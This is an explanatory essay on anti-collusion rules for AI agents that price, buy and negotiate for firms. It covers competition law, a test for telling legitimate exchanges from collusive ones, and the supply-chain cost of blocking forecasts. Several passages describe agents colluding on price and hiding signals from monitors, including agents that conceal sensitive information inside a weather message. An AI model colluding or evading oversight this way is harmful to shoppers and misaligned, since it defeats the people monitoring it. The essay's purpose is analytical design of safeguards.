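# What anti-collusion rules for AI agents cost in useful coordination, and how to weigh that cost

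## AI delegates, collusion and the restrictions used against it

Anti-collusion restrictions for AI agents are rules, instructions, filters, design choices and penalties meant to stop agents acting for different people or firms from cooperating at the expense of others. Firms now use AI agents, many of which run on large language models, to order stock, set prices, answer customers and negotiate, and one firm's agents increasingly deal with another's. Two agents that can exchange messages can use them to rig a price or to prevent a shortage. A restriction that closes the channel therefore prevents some useful cooperation along with some collusion, and whoever sets the restriction has to weigh one against the other.

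In a hypothetical online marketplace, four retailers sell portable heaters. Each runs a purchasing agent, which orders from manufacturers, and a sales agent, which sets the price that shoppers see. The marketplace gives these agents and the manufacturers' agents one shared message channel. In early October, one retailer's purchasing agent posts that it expects to need 12,000 heaters in November, 50% more than last year, because the long-range weather forecast is cold. The manufacturers' agents book extra factory time, so the retailers have heaters to sell in November. A week after that first post, a sales agent posts on the same channel that it will not sell below £60 in November. The other three sales agents raise their prices to match, and shoppers pay £60 for heaters that would have cost them £48.

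Each post consists of a product, a number and a month. Even the forecast is partly questionable, because the other retailers can read how much stock a rival plans to carry and infer something about how hard it will compete.

The retailers and manufacturers in this example are *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf an AI agent acts. An *AI delegate* is an agent with authority to negotiate, trade, plan or decide for a principal. The shoppers are *third parties* because the delegates' agreement affects them but they are not principals in it. *Coordination* happens whenever delegates adjust their actions to one another, by message, shared data or observation, whether the effect is good or bad. *Collusion* is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of principals or third parties whom the rules are meant to protect.

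Other writers define collusion by the rules it breaks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adopts the usual economic definition, a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses "algorithmic collusion" for cases where agents discover a strategy that serves their own goals but that their shared agreement prohibits. If breaking a rule were enough to make an exchange collusive, a ban on all messages would turn sharing the demand forecast into collusion, and nobody could say that the ban had stopped anything useful. A definition based on harm allows for two kinds of error. A *false block* occurs when a restriction stops a legitimate exchange,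 and *missed collusion* occurs when it lets a collusive one through.

### Forms of collusion

*AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes four forms of AI collusion, using a scheme from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In one, rivals agree to collude in the ordinary way and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 CMA case, for example, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to keep to it. In another form, called a *hub-and-spoke exchange*, rivals pass *competitively sensitive information* through a common pricing tool or adviser, the hub. This is non-public information, such as planned prices, that reduces rivals' uncertainty about one another. The exchange can work even if no rival ever sees another's data directly, because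 the hub's price recommendations reflect that data.

Delegates can also collude without exchanging information, by watching and responding to one another's actions. This is called *tacit collusion*. A pricing algorithm may follow rivals' increases and punish their cuts so predictably that undercutting is no longer profitable. An advanced system whose only goal is profit may learn to coordinate prices without any human intending it. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no channel for messages. They also distinguish open collusion from *steganographic* collusion, in which delegates hide signals in ordinary-looking text or in the size or timing of a bid. Restricting messages can address open collusion and may catch some steganographic collusion,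 but it does not address tacit collusion.

### The restrictions and how they work

The lightest restriction is a sentence in the delegate's instructions. The CMA suggests that firms using language models to set prices consider putting explicit anti-collusion constraints in the prompt and testing how its wording affects the results. Such a sentence is easy to write, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In one experiment that the CMA cites, agents instructed not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather. A delegate could also interpret an instruction not to coordinate with competitors so broadly that it stops sending forecasts to a supplier.

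A *blanket ban* forbids all communication between delegates of different principals. A marketplace enforces it by providing no communication channel. It can also use one-shot dealing, in which delegates submit prices or bids without seeing what others are submitting at the same time, as in a sealed-bid auction. A ban is attractive because nobody has to judge the content of messages. In the heater market, it stops both the price floor and the forecast. However, Idowu and colleagues point out that delegates may still coordinate through the timing and order of their actions.

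Fixed message formats let agents communicate but limit what they can say. The marketplace might accept only a product code, a quantity and a delivery week, so that a delegate has no field for a price. Reid and colleagues also recommend such formats because free-form text between agents leads to misunderstanding. They cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating. A restriction on collusion can therefore improve legitimate cooperation. But a delegate could still encode a signal in the quantities, and somebody has to think of the useful fields in advance, since delegates can't send safety warnings if the format has no field for them.

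Delayed or aggregated feedback makes it harder for a cartel to enforce its price. Colluding sellers need to see whether the others are keeping to the price so that they can punish any who are not. If the marketplace reports only last month's average price, a seller can undercut the others for weeks before they notice. Idowu and colleagues describe a related remedy that the European Commission used on container shipping lines, which were signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions instead of fining them.

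Anonymity serves much the same purpose. When delegates' pseudonyms change from round to round, they cannot form lasting partnerships or single out a defector for punishment, but they also cannot build a reputation. Reid and colleagues list reputation records among the defences against delegates that bargain dishonestly. Those records require persistent identities, so a marketplace that uses anonymity to prevent collusion loses some of its protection against fraud.

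Monitoring allows exchanges between agents to proceed and uses records of them to detect collusion. A firm or marketplace logs messages, prices, tool calls and any reasoning traces the model writes out. Statistical screens or separate overseer agents flag suspicious patterns, and auditors examine the flagged cases and a random sample of others. Reid and colleagues warn against training delegates on the monitor's reports, because that would reward collusion that the monitor cannot detect.

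Penalties and exclusion usually follow detection. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica, Guo and Lerman that penalised learning agents whenever they priced above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. A high price triggered the penalty whether or not the agents had agreed on it, so in a real market it might also fall on a seller with a better product. A marketplace can also take away a delegate's tools or shared memory, limit it to low-value transactions, suspend it, or ban it permanently. A ban has little effect if the operator can alter the model slightly and bring it back under a new name.

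### Who can impose them

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that bind any two interacting agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can change any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared framework, such as a marketplace with terms of participation. In *open environments*, agents interact with unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority, and common standards are voluntary.

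The heater marketplace is federated, so a retailer can restrict its own delegates but not its rivals'. It also has little incentive to restrict its own, since the deploying firm typically gains from algorithmic collusion at consumers' expense. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared agreement has to make the firm-level controls compulsory. The table sets out what each party could do in such a marketplace.

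| Restriction | Deploying firm | Marketplace | Model developer | Law and authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to collude | Writes it into the prompt | Requires it in its terms | Trains the model to follow it | Recommend it |
| Blanket ban | Gives its delegate no messaging tool | Supplies no channel | Little reach once others deploy the model | Could order it for named firms |
| Fixed formats | Limits what its own delegate sends | Rejects any other message | Supports a common protocol | Could recognise a standard |
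| Delayed or aggregated feedback | Limits what its own delegate sees | Controls what all participants see | Little reach | Can obtain commitments, as in container shipping |
| Anonymity | Little reach alone | Assigns and rotates identities | Little reach | Could permit or require it |
| Monitoring | Reads its own logs and reasoning traces | Compares behaviour across firms | Tests models before release | Screen market data |
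| Penalties and exclusion | Retrains or withdraws its delegate | Suspends or bars delegates | Penalises collusion in training | Fine firms and prosecute individuals |

In an open environment the marketplace column falls away, and with it the only party able to hide identities or delay information for everyone.

### Why a designer may go further than the law

Several of these measures go beyond what any statute requires, but a designer can have good reasons to adopt them. The main UK prohibition, Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, applies only to an agreement or concerted practice between firms. Delegates that settle on a high price by watching one another may fall outside it, although the CMA says it may be able to remedy this through a market investigation, which doesn't require proof of a common understanding. Some principals also need protection that competition law does not provide.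 For example, a purchasing delegate and a sales delegate may strike a deal that cheats the buyer without forming a cartel.

Deterrence is also weaker against software. An agent cannot be dismissed or held personally liable, and Idowu and colleagues stress how hard it is to trace a collusive outcome to particular model weights or training episodes. So removing the opportunity to collude can look more dependable than trying to prove a breach afterwards.

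Lopsided incentives also push firms towards broad restrictions, with less justification. A UK firm that breaks competition law risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover, and its managers risk disqualification as directors or criminal conviction. If a restriction stops a firm's delegate from sending a forecast, the firm ends up with some empty shelves, and few people will trace them to the restriction. A compliance department that makes the decision alone will therefore tend to set the restriction too broadly, even where the combined loss to firms and customers exceeds the harm prevented.

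### The boundary problem

Much of this loss would be avoided if a filter could let the forecast through and block the price floor. Idowu and colleagues call the obstacle the *boundary problem*, the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, and coordination from correlation. Monitors look for regular patterns across delegates, such as the synchronised price moves, mutually reinforcing bids, and correlated responses in supply or demand that Reid and colleagues list.

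The heater market can produce such patterns without collusion. A cold spell raises everyone's demand in the same week. Retailers that have shared a forecast place larger orders together, which is the purpose of sharing it. Delegates that run on the same model and see the same data may reach the same decision without any contact.

The conditions that favour collusion also occur in useful coordination, so they are a poor guide for telling the two apart. Economists expect stable collusion where a few parties deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, stand to gain by acting together, and can punish a partner that cheats. A good long-term supply relationship has all of these features.

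A monitor also needs a baseline for how delegates would behave if they were competing. Idowu and colleagues argue for a separate baseline in each domain rather than a universal threshold, but concede that in new applications nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. For a given detector, a stricter threshold misses less collusion but blocks more legitimate coordination. Heavy penalties may also make delegates too cautious to cooperate even where they legitimately could. Idowu and colleagues raise this chilling effect as a risk but do not measure it. It would be hard to measure from a marketplace's logs, which don't record messages that delegates never tried to send.

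### The legal position

Competition law handles the same difficulty in two ways. It condemns some agreements between rivals outright, chiefly those that fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. American lawyers call these *per se* offences, and they call an agreement with no purpose except to suppress competition a *naked restraint*. A court that finds a *per se* offence does not ask whether prices rose. US courts judge most other conduct by its effects, under the *rule of reason*. They look at the parties' market power, the likely effect on prices and output, and the claimed benefits. The £60 floor, if the delegates' principals agreed to it, is the kind of conduct the law condemns outright. The forecast would normally be judged by its effects, which would depend largely on who could read it and how much it revealed.

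Under US antitrust law, the effects that count are effects on competition. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. One respondent objected to any balancing of safety benefits against lost competition, which the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably precludes. In that case, a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety, and lost. A US court may therefore decline to count safety benefits that a marketplace designer may count in full.

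US enforcers apply these principles to software largely unchanged. *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a Justice Department official told companies in September 2026 to "know what data go in, where the outputs go". That July, a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City hotels over a shared pricing platform. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels supplied current non-public prices and occupancy data, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. The court held only that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed.

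The rule of reason works case by case and usually after the event, but a delegate needs an answer before it sends a message. Published guidance can supply part of that answer, but the United States has had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors since December 2024. The previous guidelines, from April 2000, included what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones". These are a form of *safe harbour*, meaning published conditions under which an authority undertakes not to challenge an exchange. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, whose commissioners split three to two, withdrew the guidelines because, they said, the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance. They referred firms to the statutes and case law instead.

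The agencies opened a joint public inquiry into replacement guidance on 23 February 2026, when Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was FTC chairman. The FTC invited comments on algorithmic pricing and data sharing, among other subjects, and acknowledged that many collaborations between competitors benefit consumers. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (FTC, 2026).

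Work on the guidance was still under way on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) called for safe harbours to be restored and for clarity on sharing data through common vendors. The Chamber represents businesses, which have an interest in wider permissions, though its expert panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations. No draft or final guidance had come to light by early December 2026. For now, a US marketplace that wants its delegates to share forecasts must work out what is allowed from statutes and decided cases, with no general safe harbour to protect it if it gets this wrong.

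## Telling a legitimate exchange from a collusive one

A marketplace with no safe harbour to rely on can still sort most proposed exchanges by asking five questions in order:

1. Are the parties rivals, trading partners or makers of complements (products that people use together)?
2. Is the information about the past or about intentions, about one firm or many, public or private?
3. Could the parties get the same benefit by exchanging less?
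4. Does the exchange help them detect and punish a firm that deviates from a collusive price?
5. Who gains and who pays?

The checks are ordered from least to most work. A filter can often classify the parties and the information from the message and its recipient list, but judging punishment and gains requires knowledge of the market. The early checks also settle clear cases. If one retailer's delegate proposes next month's price to another's, the marketplace can block the message without estimating its effects. If a manufacturer's delegate warns every retailer about a faulty plug, the marketplace can let the warning through.

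Many of the criteria below come from the European Commission's (2023) guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which explain how the Commission applies Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet certain conditions, including a benefit to consumers that outweighs the harm.

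### The parties

When one of two competing heater sellers raises its price, the other gains because some shoppers switch to it. Both can therefore profit by raising prices together, at the shoppers' expense. By contrast, a heater maker and a thermostat maker each want the other's price to be low, because fewer people buy either product when one becomes more expensive. A retailer and its supplier disagree about the wholesale price, but both gain from having the right number of heaters in stock. The European Commission gives suppliers and buyers more room to exchange information than it gives rivals, provided the information relates directly to their contract and they need it to improve production or distribution.

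The same fact can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it. EU competition law lets a customer show one supplier's quote to another to get a better price. If the first supplier sent that quote to its competitor, the competitor would learn how little it needed to discount.

A company can also have more than one role. A manufacturer with its own web shop both supplies retailers and competes with them, and a pricing tool used by four rivals connects all four. The marketplace therefore has to classify everyone the information will reach, including anyone who could infer it from what a recipient does next.

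### The information

The Commission says competitively sensitive information can include prices, costs, capacity, output, customers and plans to enter a market. Information about technical standards, health and safety or the general state of an industry usually does not qualify.

Sharing information about intentions is the most dangerous kind of exchange. The European Commission lists exchanges that past cases have treated as restrictions "by object", which EU law prohibits without proof of their effects, much as American courts condemn *per se* offences. The list includes future prices and production capacity, as well as forecasts of demand and sales. A heater retailer that posts its November forecast where its three rivals can read it therefore runs a greater risk in the EU than it would under the American rule of reason.

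Old data are usually safer to exchange, but there is no fixed age at which they become safe. In past cases the Commission treated firm-specific data more than a year old as historical, but it also compares the age of the data with the length of the market's pricing cycle or contracts. Where delegates reprice several times a day, last month's prices might count as historical by that measure. A learning algorithm could still use a long record of those prices to work out how a rival responds to price cuts, so the age of data is a weaker safeguard when the recipient is software than when it is a sales manager.

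Aggregation hides each firm's data only if enough firms contribute. If an average covers only two retailers, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. Similarly, the Commission treats information as public only if customers as well as competitors can get it at little cost. A petrol station's price sign meets that standard and helps drivers compare prices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) raises the case of data that every AI agent can technically reach but people cannot. By the Commission's standard, such data would not be public if shoppers could not realistically obtain them.

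Receiving information is also risky. The Commission presumes that a firm that stays active in the market has used what a competitor told it, unless the firm publicly distances itself or reports the contact. An AI delegate therefore needs instructions for handling unwanted messages, for example to refuse the information, record the refusal and alert a person.

### Whether less would do

Firms that rely on the exemption must prove that they chose the least restrictive way of getting the benefit. In the Commission's example, three firms with 80 per cent of a market exchange their individual costs to find out where they are inefficient. A third party could instead collect the figures and publish an anonymous ranking. But with only three firms in a stable market, even aggregated data might help them collude.

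A shortage can justify a wider exchange. In another of the Commission's examples, producers of essential medical products pool data on demand, stocks and capacity through a consultancy, which returns only aggregated results. The arrangement excludes prices, ends when the shortage is no longer urgent, and is open to every manufacturer of the product.

It is easier to test whether an AI agent needs a piece of information than whether a person does. A manufacturer can have its agent draw up a production plan with a data field from retailers, then again without it. If the plan comes out the same, the retailers don't need to send that field. If the plan changes a little, adding noise to the field or combining several firms' figures may preserve most of the benefit.

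### Detection and punishment

Colluding sellers are repeatedly tempted to undercut one another. Suppose each heater retailer earns 10 per period while all of them keep to the £60 floor, and 6 per period when they compete. A retailer that secretly undercuts the others earns 16 per period for the *k* periods before they notice, then 6 per period once everyone competes.

Its choice depends on the *discount factor*, *d*, which is the value today of one pound of profit next period. Keeping to the floor for ever is worth 10/(1 − d). Undercutting is worth 16(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) until the others notice and 6d^k/(1 − d) afterwards. Comparing the two gives the condition for collusion to hold:

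d^k ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here the right-hand side is (16 − 10)/(16 − 6), or 0.60. If the others notice after one period, *d* must be at least 0.60. If they take two periods, *d* must be at least the square root of 0.60, about 0.77. An exchange that cuts detection from two periods to one would therefore let sellers whose *d* is 0.70 sustain collusion, which they could not do before.

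If sellers discounted future profits only for interest, delaying their detection of price cuts would rarely prevent collusion. At 5 per cent a year, these sellers could take more than ten years to notice a price cut and still sustain the floor. But *d* also reflects the chance that the arrangement survives. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that a new seller or a replacement pricing model ends it, *d* is about 0.90 per month, ignoring interest. The floor then holds if detection takes four months, but not if it takes five. The calculation assumes that price cuts are always detected and permanently punished. It shows only that collusion can hold, since sellers must still agree on a price or reach one without agreement.

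The risk of collusion depends on how much sooner or more reliably the exchange would reveal a price cut. A retailer whose sales fall in November may not know whether the cause is mild weather or a rival's secret discount. It could find out from its rivals' sales figures, even though they describe past sales. In a very tight oligopoly, an average of those figures can be enough, because sellers can punish everyone once they know that one of them has cut its price.

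An exchange has to be compared with the same market without it. If the marketplace already displays every price, retailers can see an open price cut at once, and a demand forecast does not help them see it sooner. The Commission is more cautious about transparent markets. It reasons that they leave firms little uncertainty to compete over, so a further exchange is even more problematic. Both points can be true, because an exchange that reveals nothing new about posted prices may still expose secret discounts or future plans.

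### Who gains and who pays

An exchange can shift money from buyers to sellers even if nobody colludes. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies rivals that sell differentiated products, set prices once, and each know something about the demand for their own product. Compared with no communication, any exchange that conveys real information raises profits and total surplus (the combined gains of buyers and sellers) but lowers consumer surplus (what buyers gain above the price they pay).

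A small example in their model shows why. Two sellers have no production costs. Demand for each seller's product is independently weak (30) or strong (60), with equal probability. Each seller's sales equal that number minus half its own price plus a quarter of its rival's price. If they share nothing, a seller charges £45 when its demand is weak and £75 when it is strong. If they know each other's demand, both charge £40 when demand is weak for both and £80 when it is strong for both. When demand differs, the seller with weak demand charges £48 and the other charges £72.

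The average price is £60 with or without the exchange, but the exchange makes prices follow demand more closely, so buyers pay most when they most want the product. Expected combined profit rises from 3,825 to 3,872, while consumer surplus falls from 3,862.5 to 3,824. Total surplus rises by 8.5, but whether the exchange is an improvement depends on how much weight consumers get relative to firms. A cartel would have much larger effects. If the two sellers set prices jointly to maximise profit, the average price would be £90 and consumer surplus would fall by 44 per cent.

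The model assumes that each seller can always supply whatever buyers order, so it leaves out stock-outs. In the heater market, the main benefit of a forecast is that manufacturers make more heaters, which could easily outweigh a 1 per cent loss in consumer surplus. The result is therefore a stronger argument against sharing forecasts between pricing delegates than against sending them to whoever plans production.

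These figures also assume that rivals share information honestly, which they may not. Each seller wants the others to believe that demand is strong and raise their prices. Dai and Merotto show that when prices exceed cost, unverified public messages about demand convey no information. A neutral mediator can sometimes obtain the truth by rewarding reports of weak demand with better information, but only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Firms can avoid the problem by agreeing to share before they know their own demand and giving the mediator direct access to their data. So if rivals' pricing delegates act on one another's unverified claims, a designer should check whether repeated dealing keeps the delegates honest or whether they accept the claims uncritically.

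**When firms set quantities.** Manufacturers that commit factory time months ahead are closer to choosing how much to produce and accepting whatever price it sells for. Economists call this Cournot competition, while competition on price is called Bertrand competition. Price-setters tend to follow one another's increases, but a quantity-setter that expects its rivals to produce more will usually produce less. If a quantity-setter tells its rivals that demand is strong, they produce more and push down its price.

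Kirby (1988) reports that several early studies, including Clarke (1983) and Gal-Or (1985), found that firms that compete by setting quantities are never strictly better off sharing information. *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) compared quantity-setting with price-setting for two firms that are unsure of demand. When their products are substitutes, price-setters share and quantity-setters do not. When the products are complements, the result is reversed. Vives also found that, with substitutes, quantity-setters' refusal to share is never the best outcome for welfare. However, Lagerlöf (2003) found that once the model rules out negative prices, total surplus can be higher when firms do not know demand.

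These results suggest a test for collusion: if competing firms would lose by sharing information, firms that do share may be colluding. The test is less reliable when firms sell sufficiently different products, because innocent firms may then gain from sharing too. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, by Currarini and Feri, gives a condition for this from Raith's 1996 general model, for firms that are all unsure of the same demand. The condition depends on a ratio: the fall in a firm's price when a rival sells one more unit, divided by the fall when the firm itself does. For firms that compete by setting quantities, pooling information is profitable if this ratio is below 2/(n + 1), where *n* is the number of firms. Four firms, for example, gain from pooling if the ratio is below 0.4. Identical products have a ratio of 1, so pooling information about their demand is never profitable.

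*Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) models firms that choose how much to produce and can share data through a pool. In this model, a firm that leaves an existing pool keeps its own data secret but loses access to everyone else's. With enough firms in the pool, that loss can outweigh the advantage of secrecy.

**When the uncertainty concerns costs**, firms' incentives reverse. Li's *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (1985) found that quantity-setters fully reveal firm-specific information, such as their own costs. Gal-Or (1986) showed that price-setters prefer to conceal their costs. A low-cost seller earns most from each extra customer and so gains most when rivals charge high prices, but rivals charge less when they learn that its costs are low. Dai and Merotto find that in this setting even a mediator cannot obtain truthful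 cost reports.

Sharing cost information can still hurt buyers when firms that compete by choosing how much to produce do it willingly. Suppose the market price is 120 minus the total output of two manufacturers, and each manufacturer's unit cost is independently 12 or 36 with equal probability. Sharing moves production to the cheaper manufacturer and raises expected combined profit from 2,120 to 2,208. But it also makes total output vary less with costs, so expected consumer surplus falls from 2,084 to 2,064. When both manufacturers have low costs, for example, they make 72 units instead of 76. Ganuza and Jansen (2009) write that the literature seems to give an unambiguous "no" to the question of whether two such firms should be allowed to share cost information.

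How an exchange of cost information affects buyers depends on what else it changes. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) model firms that must spend money to learn their own costs. When a trade association passes the results on, firms stop distorting their prices to signal their costs, they invest more in learning those costs, and consumer surplus rises. *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (2021) fits a quantity-setting model to oil producers and estimates that average output would be 7 per cent higher if they knew one another's costs. In the two-manufacturer example average output does not change, so real markets may depart from the simple model in buyers' favour.

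Sharing data about customers can have the opposite effect from sharing data about demand. *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2022) models two firms that hold data on individual customers' preferences. If they share all of it, they compete harder for each customer, which helps consumers and cuts profits. Sharing only selected data can benefit consumers and firms alike. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) considers firms that pool data to train better models, which lowers their costs. Pooling becomes more attractive as their products become less similar, so the closest rivals may refuse even a useful exchange.

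An exchange may also harm firms outside it. If most of an industry pools data that a seller needs to compete, and excludes newcomers, the newcomers are at a disadvantage even if the members behave honestly. The Commission therefore looks at who can join and on what terms. It also expects firms with little market power to pass more of their savings on to consumers.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a heater retailer's AI agent sends its forecast of 12,000 units only to the agent of a manufacturer that also supplies three rival retailers. The forecast is private, specific to one firm and about the future, so a filter that looked only at content would block it. But the two firms are trading partners, and the manufacturer cannot plan production from last year's industry average. It needs the product, quantity and delivery week, but not the retailer's planned price or promotions.

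The danger is that the forecast will reach the other retailers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that shares information with a supplier may be liable if it agreed to or intended the disclosure to competitors, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The firm is not liable if the supplier passed the information on without telling the firm, and the firm could not have foreseen this. When delegates negotiate, whether a leak is foreseeable depends partly on how they are designed. A leak is easy to foresee if one manufacturer's agent negotiates with all four retailers and keeps a single memory of what they say. The agent could reveal a large order just by telling another retailer that November is almost sold out.

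The marketplace should allow the forecast if the manufacturer keeps each retailer's data separate and uses it only for production and delivery. If the manufacturer also has a web shop, the delegate that sets prices there should not see the forecast.

A manufacturer's delegate announces publicly that the company will close one of its two heater lines in March. Retailers can use the warning to find other suppliers, but competing manufacturers also learn that supply will shrink and may hold back their own output. Making the announcement public does not rule out collusion, because the Commission accepts that competitors can communicate through public statements.

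The wording of a closure announcement matters a good deal. A firm decision with a date helps customers plan, but saying that the line will close if other manufacturers also cut back invites them to collude. The Commission gives the example of a chief executive who tells investors that her industry needs a price increase and that she would follow any rival that raised prices. Repeated revisions are also suspicious, since they let firms negotiate in public. Rivals can easily check whether a factory line has closed, so an agreement to cut capacity would be fairly easy to police.

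The manufacturer could get most of the benefit by telling customers which orders it can accept after March, without commenting on the industry. The marketplace can allow this if there are many manufacturers. If there are only three or four, customers would probably pass the news on to rivals, and even a binding, unconditional notice might lead to higher prices. The marketplace then has to weigh what buyers gain from the warning against what they may lose if rivals respond by producing less.

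Rivals may agree not to exploit a vulnerable customer. Suppose a pensioner's boiler fails during a cold spell, and she tells several retailers' sales delegates that she will pay anything for a heater. The delegates agree that none of them will charge her more than the list price. A filter would block this because rivals are agreeing on a future price. Yet she pays less, and the retailers give up the extra profit. If nobody else loses, the agreement is not collusion under a definition based on harm, and stopping it is a false block. Competition law may treat it as collusion anyway, because a price ceiling agreed between rivals is an agreement on price.

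The retailers may not need to agree. Each can instruct its delegate to ignore signs of desperation when setting a price, and a retailer that charges the list price will win a desperate customer's business from one that charges more. Agreement matters more when a retailer loses the sale by showing restraint. For example, if a customer with dementia tries to buy a third heater in a week, a retailer that stops to check may lose the order to a competitor.

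Enforcing such an agreement could also help a cartel, because delegates would have to inspect one another's offers to individual customers, exposing the secret discounts that undermine cartels. A shared list of vulnerable customers could help a dishonest delegate find them. The Commission's guidelines allow some protective exchanges, such as platforms sharing the details needed to identify a seller of counterfeit goods, but that example involves no agreement on prices. It would be safer for the marketplace to set the rule on vulnerable customers and audit offers itself, while leaving each retailer free to charge less.

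## Estimating the loss when supply-chain agents cannot share forecasts

If a marketplace blocks a retailer's forecast, the manufacturer still receives the retailer's orders and can plan from those. The loss is the difference between planning from orders and planning from what shoppers buy. Orders are a poor guide to demand because they usually vary more than sales, and the variation grows with each step away from the shopper. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traces this *bullwhip effect* to four causes, the first of which is the way firms forecast.

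### How a busy week grows

Suppose shoppers buy about 1,000 heaters a week from a retailer. The retailer orders from a manufacturer, which orders heating elements from an element maker, which orders wire from a mill. The retailer, manufacturer and element maker each forecast weekly demand as the average of the last five weeks. Each week, they order enough to bring their stock, in hand or on order, back to two weeks' worth of forecast demand.

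One week, shoppers buy 1,200 heaters. The retailer's average rises by 40 and its target by 80, so it orders 1,280. The manufacturer cannot tell that 80 of those are for restocking. It treats all 1,280 as demand, applies the same rule and orders elements for 1,392. The element maker then orders wire for 1,549. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the averages, every target falls, and the mill receives an order for only 530, although shoppers have gone back to buying 1,000 a week.

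If all three firms can see the retailer's sales, each raises its forecast by 40 and its target by 80. The mill's orders then peak at 1,440 and fall to 760. The swing is smaller but remains because each firm still adjusts its own two weeks of stock.

The same rule gives a general formula. Let *D* be weekly demand, *L* the lead time in weeks and *p* the number of weeks in the average. The retailer's order in week *t* is

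q(t) = (1 + L/p) × D(t) − (L/p) × D(t − p)

If demand in one week is unrelated to demand in any other, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which is

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) give this as a lower bound in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*. The true ratio can be higher, for example because firms also revise their safety stock as their forecast errors change.

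With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the bound for one firm is 2.12. Without shared demand data, the bounds multiply along the chain, so the bound for three firms is 2.12³, or about 9.5. With shared data, all three firms use the same forecast and only their lead times add up, to a total of 6, so the bound is 1 + 2(6)/5 + 2(36)/25 = 6.28.

The figure of 9.5 is a low estimate because multiplying the bounds ignores the pattern in the orders each firm receives. A peak in those orders is followed five weeks later by a trough, and the next firm amplifies both. Applying the rule to all three firms in turn gives 13.5.

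The gap depends heavily on *L* and *p*. If the firms average demand over 20 weeks instead of five, the bound without sharing is 1.82 and the ratio with sharing is 1.78, so a ban makes very little difference. If they average over five weeks but the lead time is four, the bound without sharing is 58 and the ratio with sharing is 17. A designer should ask for *L* and *p* first. Firms cannot just choose a very long average, because it would be slow to reflect a real change in demand, such as the start of a cold winter.

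### What sharing leaves in place

Lee and colleagues' other three causes are order batching, price changes and rationing. Shared data helps less with these.

Batching happens when a retailer saves up its orders, perhaps to fill a lorry or because its planning software runs once a month. *The bullwhip effect in supply chains* (1997), a companion article by Lee and colleagues, adds that customers' order cycles can overlap, so that they all order at once. A manufacturer that can see weekly sales won't mistake a large batched order for a surge in demand, but it still has to supply the whole batch at once.

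When a supplier offers a temporary discount, customers stock up and then stop ordering. Sales data helps the supplier recognise this pattern but doesn't prevent it. Advance notice of a retailer's promotion would help more, but such notice is also information about future prices.

Rationing causes swings in orders because customers who expect to receive only part of what they order will order too much. Shared data can remove much of this problem. A supplier that knows each retailer's past sales can ration by those sales instead of by order size, and a retailer that can see its supplier has enough stock has no reason to inflate its order.

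### From variance to money

Swings in orders cost money because they leave a firm with too much stock or too little. If being one unit short costs *c_u* and having one unit too many costs *c_o*, the cheapest policy is to hold enough stock to meet demand with probability *c_u*/(*c_u* + *c_o*). *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to judge orders placed by language models. If a unit short costs £1.00 a week and a spare unit costs £0.50, the ratio is two-thirds, so the firm should accept a shortage about one week in three.

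If orders follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest expected cost is

(c_u + c_o) × φ(z) × σ

Here *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with the chosen probability below it, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. With these costs the result is 0.545σ. The cost is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so halving the variance cuts the cost by only 29 per cent.

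Suppose the retailer's weekly sales have a standard deviation of 100 heaters. The table uses the cautious figures for a chain without sharing.

| Firm receiving the orders | Variance ratio without sharing | Variance ratio with sharing | Weekly cost without sharing | Weekly cost with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 2.12 | 2.12 | £79 | £79 |
| Element maker | 4.49 | 3.88 | £116 | £107 |
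| Wire mill | 9.53 | 6.28 | £168 | £137 |

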